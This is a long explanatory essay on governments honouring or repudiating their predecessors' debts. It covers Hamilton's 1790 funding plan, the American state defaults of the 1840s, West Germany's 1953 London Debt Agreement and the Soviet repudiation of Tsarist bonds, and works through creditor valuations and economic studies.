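Assumption met more resistance. Virginia and other states that had already paid off much of their debt objected that their citizens would now pay federal taxes to relieve states that had repaid less. Hamilton accepted that the United States and the states would have to settle their accounts for the war. Until then, he proposed to charge the debts taken over from each state to that state's account, which would reduce its claim in the final settlement.

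The U.S. Congress adopted this idea in the Funding Act of August 1790. It agreed to take over at most $21.5 million of state debt and gave each state a quota. Massachusetts and South Carolina had the largest, at $4 million each, followed by Virginia at $3.5 million. If a state's creditors exchanged less than its quota, the state received interest on the difference until the final settlement. States that had already paid off much of their debt could therefore benefit too.

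Hamilton also needed votes from the South. According to Rare Newspapers, a dealer in historic newspapers, Southern states accepted the assumption of state debts in return for a national capital on the Potomac. To the extent that members traded their votes for the capital, the result is poor evidence that Congress as a whole shared Hamilton's view of credit. The bargain suggests that a government may honor a debt because those who want to pay it can offer opponents something else in return.

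### What a creditor received

George Washington University's *Funding the National Debt* explains that Hamilton wanted to fund the debt rather than repay the principal quickly. This meant setting aside federal revenue to pay interest on it regularly. Creditors could exchange their old certificates for new bonds with the same total face value, but with interest lower than the usual 6 percent.

Take a creditor with $900 of state certificates, counting both principal and unpaid interest. Under the Funding Act, he received three bonds:

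| New bond | Interest rate | Yearly interest, 1792–1800 | Yearly interest from 1801 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 6 percent | $24 | $24 |
| $200 | 6 percent, starting in 1801 | $0 | $12 |
| $300 | 3 percent | $9 | $9 |
| $900 in total | | $33 | $45 |

If the whole $900 had paid 6 percent from the start, he would have received $54 a year.

Suppose an investor trusted the government completely and wanted a return of 6 percent. At the start of 1792, when interest on these bonds began, he would value the first at $400, the second at about $118 because of the nine-year wait, and the third at $150 because it paid half the interest he wanted. The three together come to $668, or 74 cents per dollar of the old claim. By this measure, the terms alone cost creditors about a quarter of what they were owed.

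Investors had doubts, and in November 1790 a $100 bond paying 6 percent sold for less than $70. Garber priced the package at that month's rates and found it was worth only 49 cents on the dollar, or about $439 for the $900 claim. He found almost the same figure for the federal government's domestic debt, whose creditors received 6 percent bonds for the principal, a third of them deferred until 1801, and 3 percent bonds for the unpaid interest.

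Garber concludes that Hamilton, who passionately defended full payment, in effect wrote off a large part of the debt. Garber compares the exchange with Mexico's 1990 deal with its banks under the Brady plan, an American scheme for reducing poorer countries' debts. Mexico's creditors received about 41 cents on the dollar.

The loss depended heavily on when a creditor sold. The package offered for each dollar of state debt was worth 63 cents in January 1791 and 91 cents in January 1792, when the government made the exchange. Recent buyers benefited even more from the rise. Someone who paid $162 for $900 of Virginia's debt in May 1790 had bonds worth $817 by January 1792. In Massachusetts, Rhode Island and South Carolina, creditors offered more certificates than the quota allowed, so each creditor received proportionally less.

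The exchange was legally voluntary, and the Funding Act expressly preserved the rights of federal creditors who refused it. But the Act promised those creditors interest only for 1791, which in Garber's view effectively coerced them into accepting. Congress had also reduced some claims before the exchange began. It counted about $60 million of certificates from late in the war as only $5.15 million, because lenders had bought them with paper money that had lost most of its value.

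### France and the holders of paper money

Foreign creditors did better. Hamilton reported general agreement that the government should pay them exactly what their contracts required, and the Dutch continued to receive every payment. The French received less than they were owed, partly by accident. Between December 1790 and September 1792, the United States borrowed in Amsterdam to pay France nearly 30 million livres. The revolutionary government was printing money at the time, so the livre was losing value. According to Garber, the delay in paying saved the Treasury about $1.4 million.

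Hamilton's agent in Europe noticed the opportunity and recommended paying faster while it lasted. Hamilton instead promised France an "equitable allowance" for the fall in its currency. The Treasury apparently never made this allowance for these large payments, but it did settle the remaining third of the debt at the old silver value. Garber estimates that France recovered about 80 percent overall. Hamilton passed up a chance to pay even less, which suggests that he took his principles seriously, or at least valued the reputation for having them.

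Holders of Continental dollars, the notes Congress printed between 1775 and 1779 to pay for the war, fared far worse. The $80 note, for example, entitled its bearer to 80 Spanish silver dollars. In 1780, Congress began accepting the notes at only 40 to 1 against silver dollars. Ten years later Hamilton recommended keeping that rate, but Congress chose 100 to 1 and paid in the new bonds. Grubb estimates that people still held about $80 million in notes at face value. They exchanged only about $6 million of these before the offer ended in 1797, and the rest became worthless.

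The notes are hard to distinguish from the certificates on principle. Article VI covered both, and Hamilton's defense of people who bought claims cheaply would have applied to holders of notes too. Grubb thinks the two were treated differently because the country couldn't afford to pay the notes. Interest on the funded debt already took about 30 percent of federal revenue, and paying 6 percent interest on the notes at face value would have raised this to about 60 percent. Inferring from how the plan worked, Grubb also suggests that Hamilton may have avoided promising to repay principal partly to keep the two debts separate, since the notes had never paid interest.

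The same law paid the Dutch in full, gave most domestic creditors new bonds on reduced terms, and left holders of paper money with almost nothing. Lenders apparently did not take the default on paper money as a sign that the government would cheat them too.

### Did paying restore American credit?

The new 6 percent bonds sold for $68.75 in November 1790 and reached their face value of $100 by August 1791. They peaked at about $127 in February 1792 and fell to $105 by April. Sambasivam (2016) found in *What Do Bond Prices Tell Us about the Early Republic?* that prices in New York, Philadelphia and London fell again in the mid-1790s and had not recovered by 1800. He thinks inflation was a likelier cause than doubts about the government. He also notes that investors could use the bonds to pay for three-quarters of their shares in the new Bank of the United States. This added to demand, so the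 peak partly reflected the appeal of bank shares.

The funding plan cannot explain all of the early rise in prices. Federal certificates tripled in price between January 1788 and January 1790, before Congress voted on any of Hamilton's proposals. The new federal taxes are the obvious explanation. Some buyers may also have guessed that a plan like Hamilton's was coming.

Prices for the debt of the two Carolinas isolate the effect of assumption better. This debt sold for about $10 per $100 in May 1790, $40 in October, two months after Congress passed the Funding Act, and $62.50 by January. The federal government had already been collecting import duties for months by May, so most of the rise must have come from the decision to use them to pay the states' creditors. The rise shows only that investors expected payment on the old debt, and it cannot test Hamilton's claim that paying old debts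 would make new loans cheaper.

Grubb attributes the country's good credit partly to its land. Britain had recognized American claims as far west as the Mississippi, and by 1787 the states had ceded about 164 million acres to the federal government, which could sell them. Much of this land was still the home of Native nations. At 75 cents an acre, a price Grubb considers conservative, the government's land was worth $117 million in 1790, well above the $77 million of debt the government funded. At Hamilton's own figure of 30 cents, the land would have been worth only $49 million and the government would have been insolvent. Grubb thinks Hamilton's figure was too low and that he may have chosen it to discourage Congress from swapping land for debt.

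The Funding Act pledged the proceeds of western land to the debt, so contemporaries saw a connection. But the government had most of this land by 1787, and investors were still offering less than $12 for its certificates in January 1788. The government also raised only about $1 million from land sales before 1800. The land could have reassured lenders who already expected the government to collect taxes and pay interest, but it seems less likely that the land would have persuaded them by itself.

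Peace also helped. The United States fought no large war between 1783 and 1812, so its new promises faced no severe test while it was building a reputation. A war could have cut off trade, and with it the import duties that were the government's main source of revenue.

New borrowing is better evidence of whether Hamilton's policy worked, and the results were mixed. In early 1791 the American agent in Amsterdam reported that 5 percent bonds were selling at or just below face value and that new ones could sell at face value. A Dutch loan in 1784 had cost 6.65 percent after fees. But the Dutch were the only creditors the old Congress had always paid, so their confidence may have come as much from that record as from Hamilton's treatment of the others.

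In 1804 the United States issued $11.25 million of 6 percent bonds to buy the Louisiana territory from France, and sold them through bankers in Amsterdam and London. Investors in London still held almost $4 million of these bonds when the United States went to war with Britain in 1812. Hamilton had argued that a government should pay even the citizens of an enemy country, and his successors kept sending interest to London through a naval blockade and after British troops burned the Treasury building. By then refusing would have been easy and probably popular, so these payments are better evidence of commitment than anything Congress did in 1790.

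Hamilton's main reason for paying was to secure credit in wartime, yet even with that reputation the government had great difficulty borrowing during the war. It sold 6 percent bonds well below face value and resorted to short-term Treasury notes that circulated like money. *Costs of Financing U.S. Federal Debt Under a Gold Standard* (Payne, Szőke and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yields investors demanded on federal bonds from 1791 to 1933, and finds that American debt carried a premium for the risk of default until the end of the nineteenth century. An earlier version, *Costs of Financing US Federal Debt* (2022), finds that American yields fell below British ones in the 1880s. Paying the old debts quickly enabled the United States to borrow, but it took about ninety years to borrow as cheaply as Britain.

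### The 1840s: Congress declines to do it again

The states borrowed heavily in the 1820s and 1830s for canals, railroads and banks. When hard times came in 1839 and 1840, foreign investors and some Whig newspapers pressed the federal government to take over these debts too. According to American Heritage, opponents argued in the press that if the states defaulted, English investors would sell their bonds for a fraction of the face value and Americans could buy them up. This reasoning is almost the opposite of Hamilton's, since it treats the creditors' loss as the country's gain.

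Congress refused. Sargent and Le Cacheux argue that the assumption of 1790 had led people to expect another rescue, and that correcting this expectation in the 1840s was costly. According to a podcast summary published by Econlib, federal bonds began to sell at a discount because foreign creditors did not distinguish between the United States and Ohio. Cole and Kehoe's idea that distrust can spread from one relationship to another seems to apply, although here it spread to a government that had not defaulted. Most states then amended their constitutions to require balanced budgets, which they might not have done if Congress had paid.

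Eight states and one territory defaulted between 1841 and 1843. Cole and colleagues compared their model with these defaults, and English (1996), in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, uses them to test why governments pay. Foreign creditors could not boycott a single state, and the Eleventh Amendment prevented them from collecting through the federal courts. English concludes that most states eventually repaid in full to preserve their access to lenders.

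Klein (2011), in *Sovereign States Default, Repudiate; Sun Still Rises*, quotes English, who reports that the states that repaid their debts could borrow more in the years before the Civil War, while most of those that did not repay could not. The exceptions were two states that repudiated part of their debt, paid the rest for a while, and then borrowed again. Lenders evidently accepted less than full payment in some cases, as they had when the federal government abandoned the Continental dollar.

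*Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure* offers a different explanation, based on how each state raised its money. States on the eastern seaboard had avoided property taxes, which were unpopular, while frontier states already relied on them and had less room to raise more. Maryland and Pennsylvania resumed payment, with back interest, once they had enacted a property tax. If this explanation is right, the states that repaid may have been those that could still raise taxes, and lenders would have considered them safer borrowers anyway. English's comparison would then overstate how much repaying improved a state's credit. But Maryland and Pennsylvania still had to decide to impose an unpopular tax to repay creditors who could not sue them, and wanting to borrow again is a plausible reason they did.

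## West Germany and the London Debt Agreement of 1953

West Germany was founded in 1949 in the American, British and French occupation zones. It had better grounds for disowning its predecessor than the United States had in 1790. Most of the foreign debts it inherited dated from before Hitler took power, and his government had defaulted on them. West Germany nevertheless accepted liability in 1951, and two years later it signed the London Debt Agreement, which cut its foreign debts by about half. Three of its main creditors were also its occupiers, so it is hard to say how freely it chose.

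### What Germany owed

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to pay reparations but did not fix the total. Guinnane (2004), in *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung* (roughly, "coming to terms with the financial past"), explains that German leaders had little reason to raise the money, because the Allies would probably ask for more if Germany raised it. Germany mostly borrowed instead. Its main foreign loans were the Dawes loan of 1924 and the Young loan of 1930, named after the Americans behind two plans to make reparations manageable. German states, cities, companies and churches also sold bonds abroad.

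Many of these borrowers defaulted during the Depression. From 1933 Hitler's government made private debtors pay into a government office instead of sending money abroad. It then offered foreign creditors various kinds of part-payment, and they rejected most of them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Debt Agreements with the Federal Republic of Germany* (1953), a report urging the US Senate to approve the London settlement, gives the prewar debts at the end of 1950, as the London conference later adjusted them:

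| Prewar debt, with unpaid interest | Total, $ million | Held by Americans, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Dawes loan | 115.7 | 59.8 |
| Young loan | 311.6 | 72.1 |
| Other debts of the central government | 300.8 | 126.6 |
| Bonds of German states and cities | 72.1 | 28.9 |
| Company bonds | 228.8 | 126.4 |
| Short-term bank loans frozen by a moratorium | 137.1 | 34.4 |
| Commercial and other private debts | 471.5 | 98.4 |
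| Total | 1,637.6 | 546.6 |

About half of this was private debt, which a new government doesn't normally inherit. But foreign currency was so scarce after the war that the occupying powers controlled all payments abroad. A German company needed Allied consent to repay an American bank and borrow from it again. The Allies did not want to favor one group of creditors over the rest, so they needed a single plan for public and private debts.

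The occupying powers were large creditors themselves. By June 1951 the United States had supplied West Germany with about $3 billion in food, fuel and other aid, nearly twice the total of the prewar debts. The United States, Britain and France expected some repayment, and their claims had priority over those of other creditors.

### Adenauer's letter

In October 1950 the Allied High Commission, through which the three powers supervised West Germany, wrote to Chancellor Konrad Adenauer. The Allies were preparing to let his government conduct its own foreign relations, and they wanted it to accept the Reich's prewar foreign debts at the same time. They also described it as the only German government that could speak for Germany until reunification, and the only one entitled to the Reich's rights. An Allied paper from that year in the US State Department's files also linked the Reich's rights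 to its obligations. West Germany wanted the world to treat it as the same state as the Reich, which gave it a motive to accept the debts that had little to do with lenders.

Adenauer replied on March 6, 1951, in a letter that the UK Foreign Office published in *Exchange of Notes* (1951). He confirmed that the Federal Republic was responsible for the Reich's prewar foreign debts. He also accepted responsibility for interest that fell due on Austrian government bonds between Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 and the end of the war. He acknowledged the debt for postwar aid in principle and agreed that it should take priority.

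Adenauer accepted legal liability for the whole prewar debt but promised no particular sum, and he attached conditions. The amount and manner of payment had to take account of West Germany's capacity to pay and of the fact that it governed only part of the old Reich. The settlement could not upset its economy or drain its foreign currency, and the parties would revise it once Germany reunited and a final peace treaty became possible. The Allies confirmed these conditions the same day.

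Bonn had tried to get more, according to a February cable from John McCloy, the US high commissioner, *The United States High Commissioner for Germany (McCloy) to the Secretary of State* (1951). A committee of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, had approved two draft letters. The first was close to the one Adenauer eventually sent, and the second linked the debts to German property that foreign countries had seized. Adenauer's negotiator, Herbert Blankenhorn, explained that Bonn hoped to recover whatever those countries had not yet sold and did not want German voters to think it had given up. The Allied advisers suggested dropping or changing the second letter, and the published agreement contains nothing about returning seized property. In this exchange the Germans bargained over conditions and compensation but did not dispute their liability for the debts.

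Adenauer's government gained something other than credit by accepting the old debt: the Allies immediately relaxed the occupation. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Allies could issue the documents that did this once the two sides had agreed on the wording of the debt assurance. The documents included the first revision of the Occupation Statute, which set out the powers the Allies kept for themselves. The department's document list, *Revision of the Occupation Statute for Germany and the Charter of the Allied High Commission*, dates the revision to the same day as Adenauer's letter.

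### The terms agreed in London

Negotiations over the amount began in the summer of 1951. At the main conference, held in London from February 28 to August 8, 1952, representatives of 28 creditor countries and groups of private creditors met a German delegation led by the banker Hermann Abs. According to *The Economist*, Germany's first offer was "derisory". West Germany, the United States and 17 other creditor countries signed the final agreement on February 27, 1953. The Bundestag at first refused to ratify it but later did, and the agreement took effect that September.

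Governments could not sign away private creditors' claims, so they declared the terms reasonable and recommended them to creditors. Each debtor then made an offer that its creditors could accept or refuse. But a creditor who refused had few alternatives, since payments could leave Germany only under the agreement.

*The Economic Consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (Galofré-Vilà, McKee and colleagues, 2016) reports that the settlement reduced Germany's prewar and postwar debts from 29.7 billion German marks (DM) to DM 14.5 billion. Guinnane also puts the reduction at about half. The US government cut its claim for aid from $3 billion to $1 billion, which Germany would repay over 35 years. At the exchange rate of DM 4.2 to the dollar, this cut was worth about DM 8.5 billion, more than half of the total reduction. Britain and France cut their aid claims by about a quarter and waived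 the interest.

Private creditors kept their principal, though those whose contracts promised payment in gold had to accept an amount calculated in dollars. Their losses came mainly from lower interest and later payment. The Dawes loan's interest rate fell from 7 percent to 5.5 percent for bonds sold in America and 5 percent for the others. The Young loan's rate fell from 5.5 percent to 5 or 4.5 percent. Germany paid only interest on both loans for the first five years and started repaying principal in 1958. The final repayment dates moved to 1969 for the Dawes loan and 1980 for the Young loan.

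To see what this meant, take an American who held a $1,000 Young bond. Suppose, as a simplification, that he had received no interest for the ten years to the end of 1944 or for the eight years after that. At the original 5.5 percent, and without interest on the late payments, Germany owed him $1,990. The settlement gave him:

- a $1,000 bond paying 5 percent until 1980, worth about $930 in 1953 to an investor who wanted a return of 5.5 percent;
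- for the first ten years' interest, which the conference recalculated at 4.5 percent, a $450 bond paying 3 percent for 20 years, worth about $315;
- for the interest from 1945 to 1952, a claim that Germany would honor only if it reunited.

If he gave the last item no value, he received about 63 cents per dollar of his claim. By a similar calculation, Hamilton's terms in 1790 were worth 74 cents per dollar to someone who fully trusted the government.

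The deferred interest was an unusual kind of debt. Guinnane notes that governments rarely issue bonds whose payment depends on a future event, because they can usually influence the event. If a government owed less whenever tax revenue was low, it could let revenue fall. West Germany had little control over whether the country reunited, so creditors didn't need to worry that it would avoid reunification to save money. The arrangement also met West Germany's objection to carrying the whole debt while it governed only part of the country. The promise was worth little in 1953. Even an investor who knew that reunification would come in 1990 would have paid only about $50 for the right to receive $360 then.

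Galofré-Vilà and colleagues describe two further protections. Debt payments could not exceed 3 percent of West Germany's export revenue, and creditors would renegotiate if the burden proved heavier than expected. Germany was meant to pay out of its trade earnings, which gave creditor countries a reason to buy its goods. Exports grew so fast that Germany never needed to ask for easier terms.

The halving covers only the debts that the conference agreed to discuss. Article 5 of the treaty, published as the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement on German External Debts* (1959), excluded governments' claims from the two world wars and postponed them. A separate agreement provided $97.5 million for Americans whom Germany had harmed before and during the First World War. But countries that Germany had invaded in the Second World War had to wait for a final peace settlement before they could press for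 reparations. If those claims were counted among the Reich's debts, the share that West Germany honored would be much smaller.

### Why the creditors accepted so little

Guinnane thinks the creditors had learned from the 1920s, when investors could not tell what Germany would have to pay and German leaders gained little by paying. The London terms set fixed amounts that West Germany could afford. He also sees the agreement as a practical judgment about Germany's role in Western Europe's economy and defense. A private lender would normally care more about being repaid than about a former borrower's prosperity, but the American and British governments wanted West Germany to be strong enough to stand against the Soviet Union.

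American officials had to defend this reasoning before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Some senators noticed that the government was writing off two-thirds of its own claim while private bondholders kept all their principal. They suspected that American taxpayers would in effect be paying the bondholders, and the officials agreed. But the officials argued that Germany could not afford to pay everyone in full. Other European countries had received most of their American aid as grants, and even after the reduction Germany would repay about a third of its aid, compared with 13 percent for Britain and 8 percent for France, not counting large loans both received just after the war. The West German government also would not have agreed to any way of handling the prewar debts until it knew how much it owed for aid.

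The committee disliked the write-down but accepted it because its members feared that the United States might have to go on supporting Germany if the country could not borrow and trade normally. The lenders in Eaton and Gersovitz's model and in the signalling model have no such reason to forgive a debt, because they do not have to support a borrower who stays poor.

### Did the settlement help West Germany?

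West Germany's economy grew by about 7.5 percent a year in the 1950s, the fastest rate in Europe. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues studied how much the debt settlement contributed to this growth. They combined government budget data with figures from the Bundesbank, the West German central bank, whose monthly reports go back to August 1948. In the 2016 version of their study, they argued that the settlement made borrowing cheaper, freed money for public spending and helped stabilize prices.

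Galofré-Vilà and colleagues measure borrowing costs by the gap between the yields on German and American ten-year government bonds. Before the negotiations, the gap was between 3 and 3.3 percentage points. It was 3.14 points in June 1951, when negotiations began, and fell to 2.51 points a year later and 1.83 points in June 1953. They conclude that investors stopped expecting another default once the two sides began negotiating.

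The timing fits this explanation only in part. Adenauer had accepted the debts in March 1951, but the decline began with the negotiations in June, so investors may have cared more about a workable payment plan than about the admission of liability. The economy was also growing by about 8 percent a year, and West Germany had begun to earn large trade surpluses, which would have reassured investors anyway. After the agreement took effect, the gap rose again to between 2 and 3 points. This was still below its level before the decline, but one might have expected the gap to narrow further once creditors had a signed and ratified settlement.

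Galofré-Vilà and colleagues divided public spending into 14 categories and followed them from 1948 to 1962. They compared four categories of social spending (health, education, housing and economic development) with the other ten. The two groups grew at about the same rate before 1953, but social spending grew faster afterward. Its share of the budget rose by about 1.65 percentage points relative to the other categories. The result weakened when they assumed that the change began after 1953, which supports their choice of date.

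But comparing parts of one budget can show only that the government's priorities changed, not that debt relief gave it more to spend. Adenauer promised better social welfare in his campaign for the September 1953 election. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues answer that the finance minister, Fritz Schäffer, had deliberately delayed social reform until the debts were settled. They add that West Germany had no army yet, so the money could not go to defense.

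In *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement*, the published version of the study, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate what West Germany would have spent without debt relief. They used the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in for West Germany from a weighted mixture of other countries. If, for example, a mixture of 60 percent Italy and 40 percent Norway had closely matched West Germany's spending, income and exports up to 1953, but its spending then grew more slowly, the gap would be an estimate of what debt relief had added. In the actual study, a computer chose weights for 15 countries so that the mixture would match West Germany's exports, income per person, population and inflation.

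Spending in West Germany and in the stand-in followed similar paths until the agreement, then diverged. The study estimates that West German spending might have been 17 percent lower without debt relief. However, this estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed in West Germany after 1953 but not in the other countries. Tax revenue also rose well above the stand-in's, although the agreement did not raise any taxes. Debt relief may have increased revenue by speeding up growth, as Galofré-Vilà and colleagues suggest, but an export boom with other causes would produce the same pattern.

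As Galofré-Vilà and colleagues acknowledge, Germany had paid nothing on most of these debts for about two decades, so the agreement increased its payments. It saved money only compared with full repayment, which nobody expected. If Bonn had gone on paying nothing, it would have had more to spend at home in the short run but less access to foreign lenders and markets. The study does not estimate how well West Germany would have done in that case, which is the comparison that matters most to a successor deciding whether to settle.

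Three earlier measures also contributed to the recovery. In 1948 the Allies replaced the old currency with the Deutsche Mark, converted most savings at 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones, and wiped out the government's domestic debt. The Marshall Plan, the American program of aid to Europe, gave West Germany $1.4 billion. It also protected the country from creditors, because the United States asked other aid recipients to hold back their claims until Germany had repaid its Marshall aid. From 1950 the European Payments Union made trade easier by giving short-term credit to members that temporarily imported more than they exported.

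These measures weaken the case that the London agreement stabilized prices, since the mark had already settled at about 4.2 to the dollar by the early 1950s. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues accept that the agreement depended on the earlier reforms and that they can't measure precisely how much it added to growth. The agreement probably helped, but the recovery had started before West Germany paid its old creditors anything.

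Foreign lenders did best among the Reich's creditors, as they had in the United States in 1790. Germans who held the Reich's domestic bonds lost everything in the 1948 currency reform, while a New York investor with a Young bond kept his principal. The Federal Republic did not make this choice, since it was not founded until 1949.

### East Germany's refusal

The German Democratic Republic, which the communists established in the Soviet zone in October 1949, was a second successor to the Reich. It presented itself as a break with the old Germany and took no responsibility for the Reich's foreign bonds. According to Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, East German newspapers described the London agreement as a deal among war criminals, concocted by Wall Street.

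West Germany accepted the Reich's own debts in full, including some contracted by defunct states such as Prussia, but not the bonds of cities that were now in the East. Guinnane thought it would have been perverse to make West Germans repay what Dresden or Leipzig had borrowed. Holders of those cities' bonds therefore depended on the East German government, which did not recognize their claims.

East Germany would probably have been isolated from the West even if it had accepted the Reich's debts. It received no Marshall aid and took no part in the European Payments Union, and most Western governments did not recognize it until the early 1970s. But the Soviet Union kept its allies out of the Marshall Plan, and the Western powers had declared Bonn the only legitimate German government by October 1950, before either German state had settled any of the Reich's debts. Western governments were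 punishing East Germany for its politics and its dependence on Moscow, so its isolation does not show how much it lost by refusing to pay.

East Germany's later history suggests that it suffered little for leaving the Reich's bonds unpaid. It gained recognition after the two German states reached a political understanding, without settling the bonds, and Western banks lent it large sums in the 1970s and 1980s. Many bankers assumed that the Soviet Union would help if East Germany got into trouble, so their loans are weak evidence of its own reputation. In the 1980s East Germany did pay a few Western countries for property it had taken from their citizens, but those claims concerned its own conduct and not the Reich's borrowing.

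East Germany could also afford less than West Germany. The Soviet Union took reparations from East Germany until 1953, while the Western powers sent aid to West Germany and wrote off much of the cost. Even if an East German government had wanted to pay the bondholders, it would have had very little foreign currency to pay them with.

### How free was Bonn to refuse?

American officials described West Germany's agreement to pay as voluntary. The Allies did not dictate the final terms, and Bonn used its bargaining power well. Abs opened with a very low offer and obtained a settlement that the European press thought better than expected for both sides. But in 1951 the occupying powers still controlled Bonn's foreign relations, and they had told Adenauer what they expected him to accept before they would give up any of that control. The agreement was voluntary mainly in that he could have refused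 and waited longer for them to give it up.

It is uncertain how long Adenauer would have had to wait. After the Korean War started in June 1950, the Western powers increasingly wanted West Germany as an ally, so they might have relaxed the occupation anyway. He would still have been taking a large risk with his main foreign policy goal, which Guinnane describes as bringing West Germany into the West's economic and military alliances.

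Refusing the prewar debts could also have been expensive. The London tally put them at about $1.6 billion, public and private, of which the central government owed only $728 million. The United States wrote off $2 billion of its claim for aid. If that reduction depended on Bonn's accepting the prewar debts, Bonn gained more than it gave up, even before any new borrowing. The United States might have reduced its claim anyway, since it had given other European countries most of their aid as grants. But American officials treated the two sets of debts as parts of one bargain, so Bonn could not count on getting the reduction alone.

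Adenauer said that the world would not trust the German economy unless it saw Germany take its old obligations seriously, and Abs later claimed that the settlement had restored the country's creditworthiness. How West Germany used its credit is better evidence than these statements.

The two versions of the study by Galofré-Vilà and colleagues differ on how much West Germany borrowed abroad after 1953. In 2016 they wrote that it "borrowed massively abroad" and put its new foreign debt at about DM 15 billion by 1964. In the published article they write that it took on no significant foreign debt until the mark rose in value in March 1961. The difference may arise partly because the 2016 figure includes German bonds that foreigners bought. Either way, the government did not act as if it had settled in order to borrow. West Germany had become a net creditor by the mid-1950s, and it repaid so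 much ahead of schedule that the London debts fell to about a sixth of their original size within a decade.

Credit was probably more important to German companies than to the government. The companies needed trade loans and foreign currency, and American and British banks still had claims against them from before the war. Abs told Adenauer that settling the debts was a precondition for making the mark freely exchangeable for dollars. Once the agreement took effect, the government quickly began to lift its restrictions on moving money into and out of the country. A government may settle debts so that its citizens can do business abroad, although in most models of sovereign debt the borrower is the government itself.

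Regaining sovereignty therefore seems to have been the stronger motive in 1951, when Adenauer accepted the debts and the Allies relaxed the occupation on the same day. The desire for normal commercial relations better explains why Bonn went on to negotiate and ratify actual payments. Moral conviction may have contributed too. In September 1952, while the debt settlement awaited signature, West Germany agreed to send goods to Israel over twelve years, worth roughly half of Israel's restitution claim. No lender required the agreement with Israel, although it also served Adenauer's aim of making Germany respectable again.

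Germany made the last payments long after the occupation had ended. Two days after reunification in October 1990, the German Debt Administration announced that it would issue bonds for the interest deferred in 1953, and Germany finished paying them off in October 2010. By 1990 no foreign power could have forced it to pay, and lenders were unlikely to stop lending to it over a small sum left from the 1920s. But the Federal Republic had itself agreed in London to pay this interest, so the payments were no longer a test of whether a successor would honor someone else's promise.

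## Russia, France and the Tsarist bonds, 1918 to 1997

West Germany accepted its predecessor's foreign debts within two years of its founding. The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in November 1917, annulled their predecessors' debts within three months. The Soviet Union never accepted them, and in the 1990s its successor, the Russian Federation, paid France little more than 1% of what French bondholders claimed. Russia returned to the international bond market in the same month that it came to terms with France, but it sold the new bonds before the agreement, so the timing does not show that it paid in order to borrow again.

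### The decree of 1918

In February 1918 the Soviet government annulled every loan that earlier Russian governments had taken out. *Frozen Russian Assets as a Vulture Fund Target*, an article by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, quotes the decree: "All foreign loans, without exception, are unconditionally annulled." The decree covered about 60 billion rubles of debt, of which 16 billion was foreign.

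The Bolsheviks could claim that lenders had known the risk, because in 1905 a revolutionary council in Saint Petersburg had warned Western bankers that a victorious revolution would not repay loans to the Tsar. The Bolsheviks also did not reject debt in general. *Russia*, an article in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, quotes a defender of the decree who insisted that the revolution fully recognized "its own obligations".

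At first, the new government lost little by refusing to pay. Russia was losing a war and its finances had collapsed, so it could hardly have paid its foreign creditors in 1918 even if it had wanted to. The later decades are more informative, because the Soviet Union then had gold and export earnings and still did not pay.

The decree hurt French savers particularly badly. In the four decades before 1914, investors in France bought 30 million Russian bonds, which paid for projects such as the Trans-Siberian railroad, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996). When the French government drew up a list of holders in 1919, 1.6 million people came forward. *Russian loans never die* (Toussaint, 2017) reports that Russian bonds made up about a third of the foreign bonds held in France. *Les emprunts russes sur la place de Paris* (Bonin, 2018) describes the repudiation as exceptionally radical and notes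 that French creditors tried repeatedly to recover their money between 1919 and 1926.

### Why repudiated bonds still had buyers

Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, found that the price of a representative Tsarist bond in Paris fell only a little when the Soviets announced the repudiation, even though a bond should be nearly worthless once the borrower says it owes nothing. Over the next two years the price stayed fairly high and even rose.

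Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane (2006), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, tried to work out what the buyers were hoping for. They collected Paris prices of one Tsarist bond from 1915 to 1919, before and after the repudiation. Many of its price movements had nothing to do with Russia, because news about the war or French finances moved every bond in Paris. To remove these movements, they used a structural vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several prices from their past values and then sorts the prediction errors by likely cause. They used the French 3 percent rente, a government bond, to represent the Paris market as a whole (Landon-Lane and Oosterlinck, *Hope springs eternal*, working-paper version).

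For example, the Russian bond might usually fall by 2 percent when the rente unexpectedly falls by 2 percent in a week. If the Russian bond falls by 7 percent instead, the other 5 points reflect something specific to Russia. Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane linked such movements after the repudiation to news about the Russian civil war, negotiations with the Soviets, and hopes that someone else would pay the bondholders in full or in part.

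A later book, Oosterlinck and Bulger's *Hope Springs Eternal* (2016), lists several outcomes that investors were betting on. The Soviets might recognize the debt, or their enemies might win the civil war and pay it. The French government or French banks might also rescue the bondholders, which was plausible because so many voters held the bonds.

Several unlikely outcomes can add up to a substantial price. Imagine that investors in 1918 saw a 25 percent chance that the Bolsheviks would lose and the next government would pay 80 cents on the dollar, a 20 percent chance that France would pay 50 cents, and a 15 percent chance that the Bolsheviks would settle for 40 cents. Ignoring the delay and the risk, a bond with a face value of $100 would be worth

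0.25 × $80 + 0.20 × $50 + 0.15 × $40 = $36.

In this example, investors see a 40 percent chance of getting nothing, and only $6 of the price depends on the Bolsheviks' willingness to pay. So a high price for repudiated debt is poor evidence that investors trust the government that repudiated it.

Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane argue that the prices mostly reflected the possibility of extreme events that never happened. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. In turbulent years there is enough news that a researcher can find a matching event for most price movements. And because none of the rescues investors hoped for happened, nobody can check whether they judged the odds sensibly.

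### Genoa and the credit that followed

The Soviets and their creditors came closest to a general bargain in the spring of 1922, at the Genoa conference on rebuilding Europe's economy. Britain and France wanted Soviet Russia to recognize the old debts and to return or pay for the foreign property it had nationalized. The Soviet delegates were willing to discuss the prewar debts in return for large loans and diplomatic recognition. They also presented a bill, larger than the debts, for the damage Allied troops had done by intervening in the civil war. The Soviets would not accept the debts without new money, which the creditors would not lend to a government that denied its debts.

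During the Genoa conference, Germany signed a separate treaty with Soviet Russia at nearby Rapallo, in which the two countries restored diplomatic relations and gave up their financial claims on each other. The conference ended without a debt agreement. Britain and France recognized the Soviet government in 1924 without first settling the bonds. In 1926 the German government guaranteed a large export credit to the Soviet Union, and other industrial countries later offered credit to help their manufacturers sell there.

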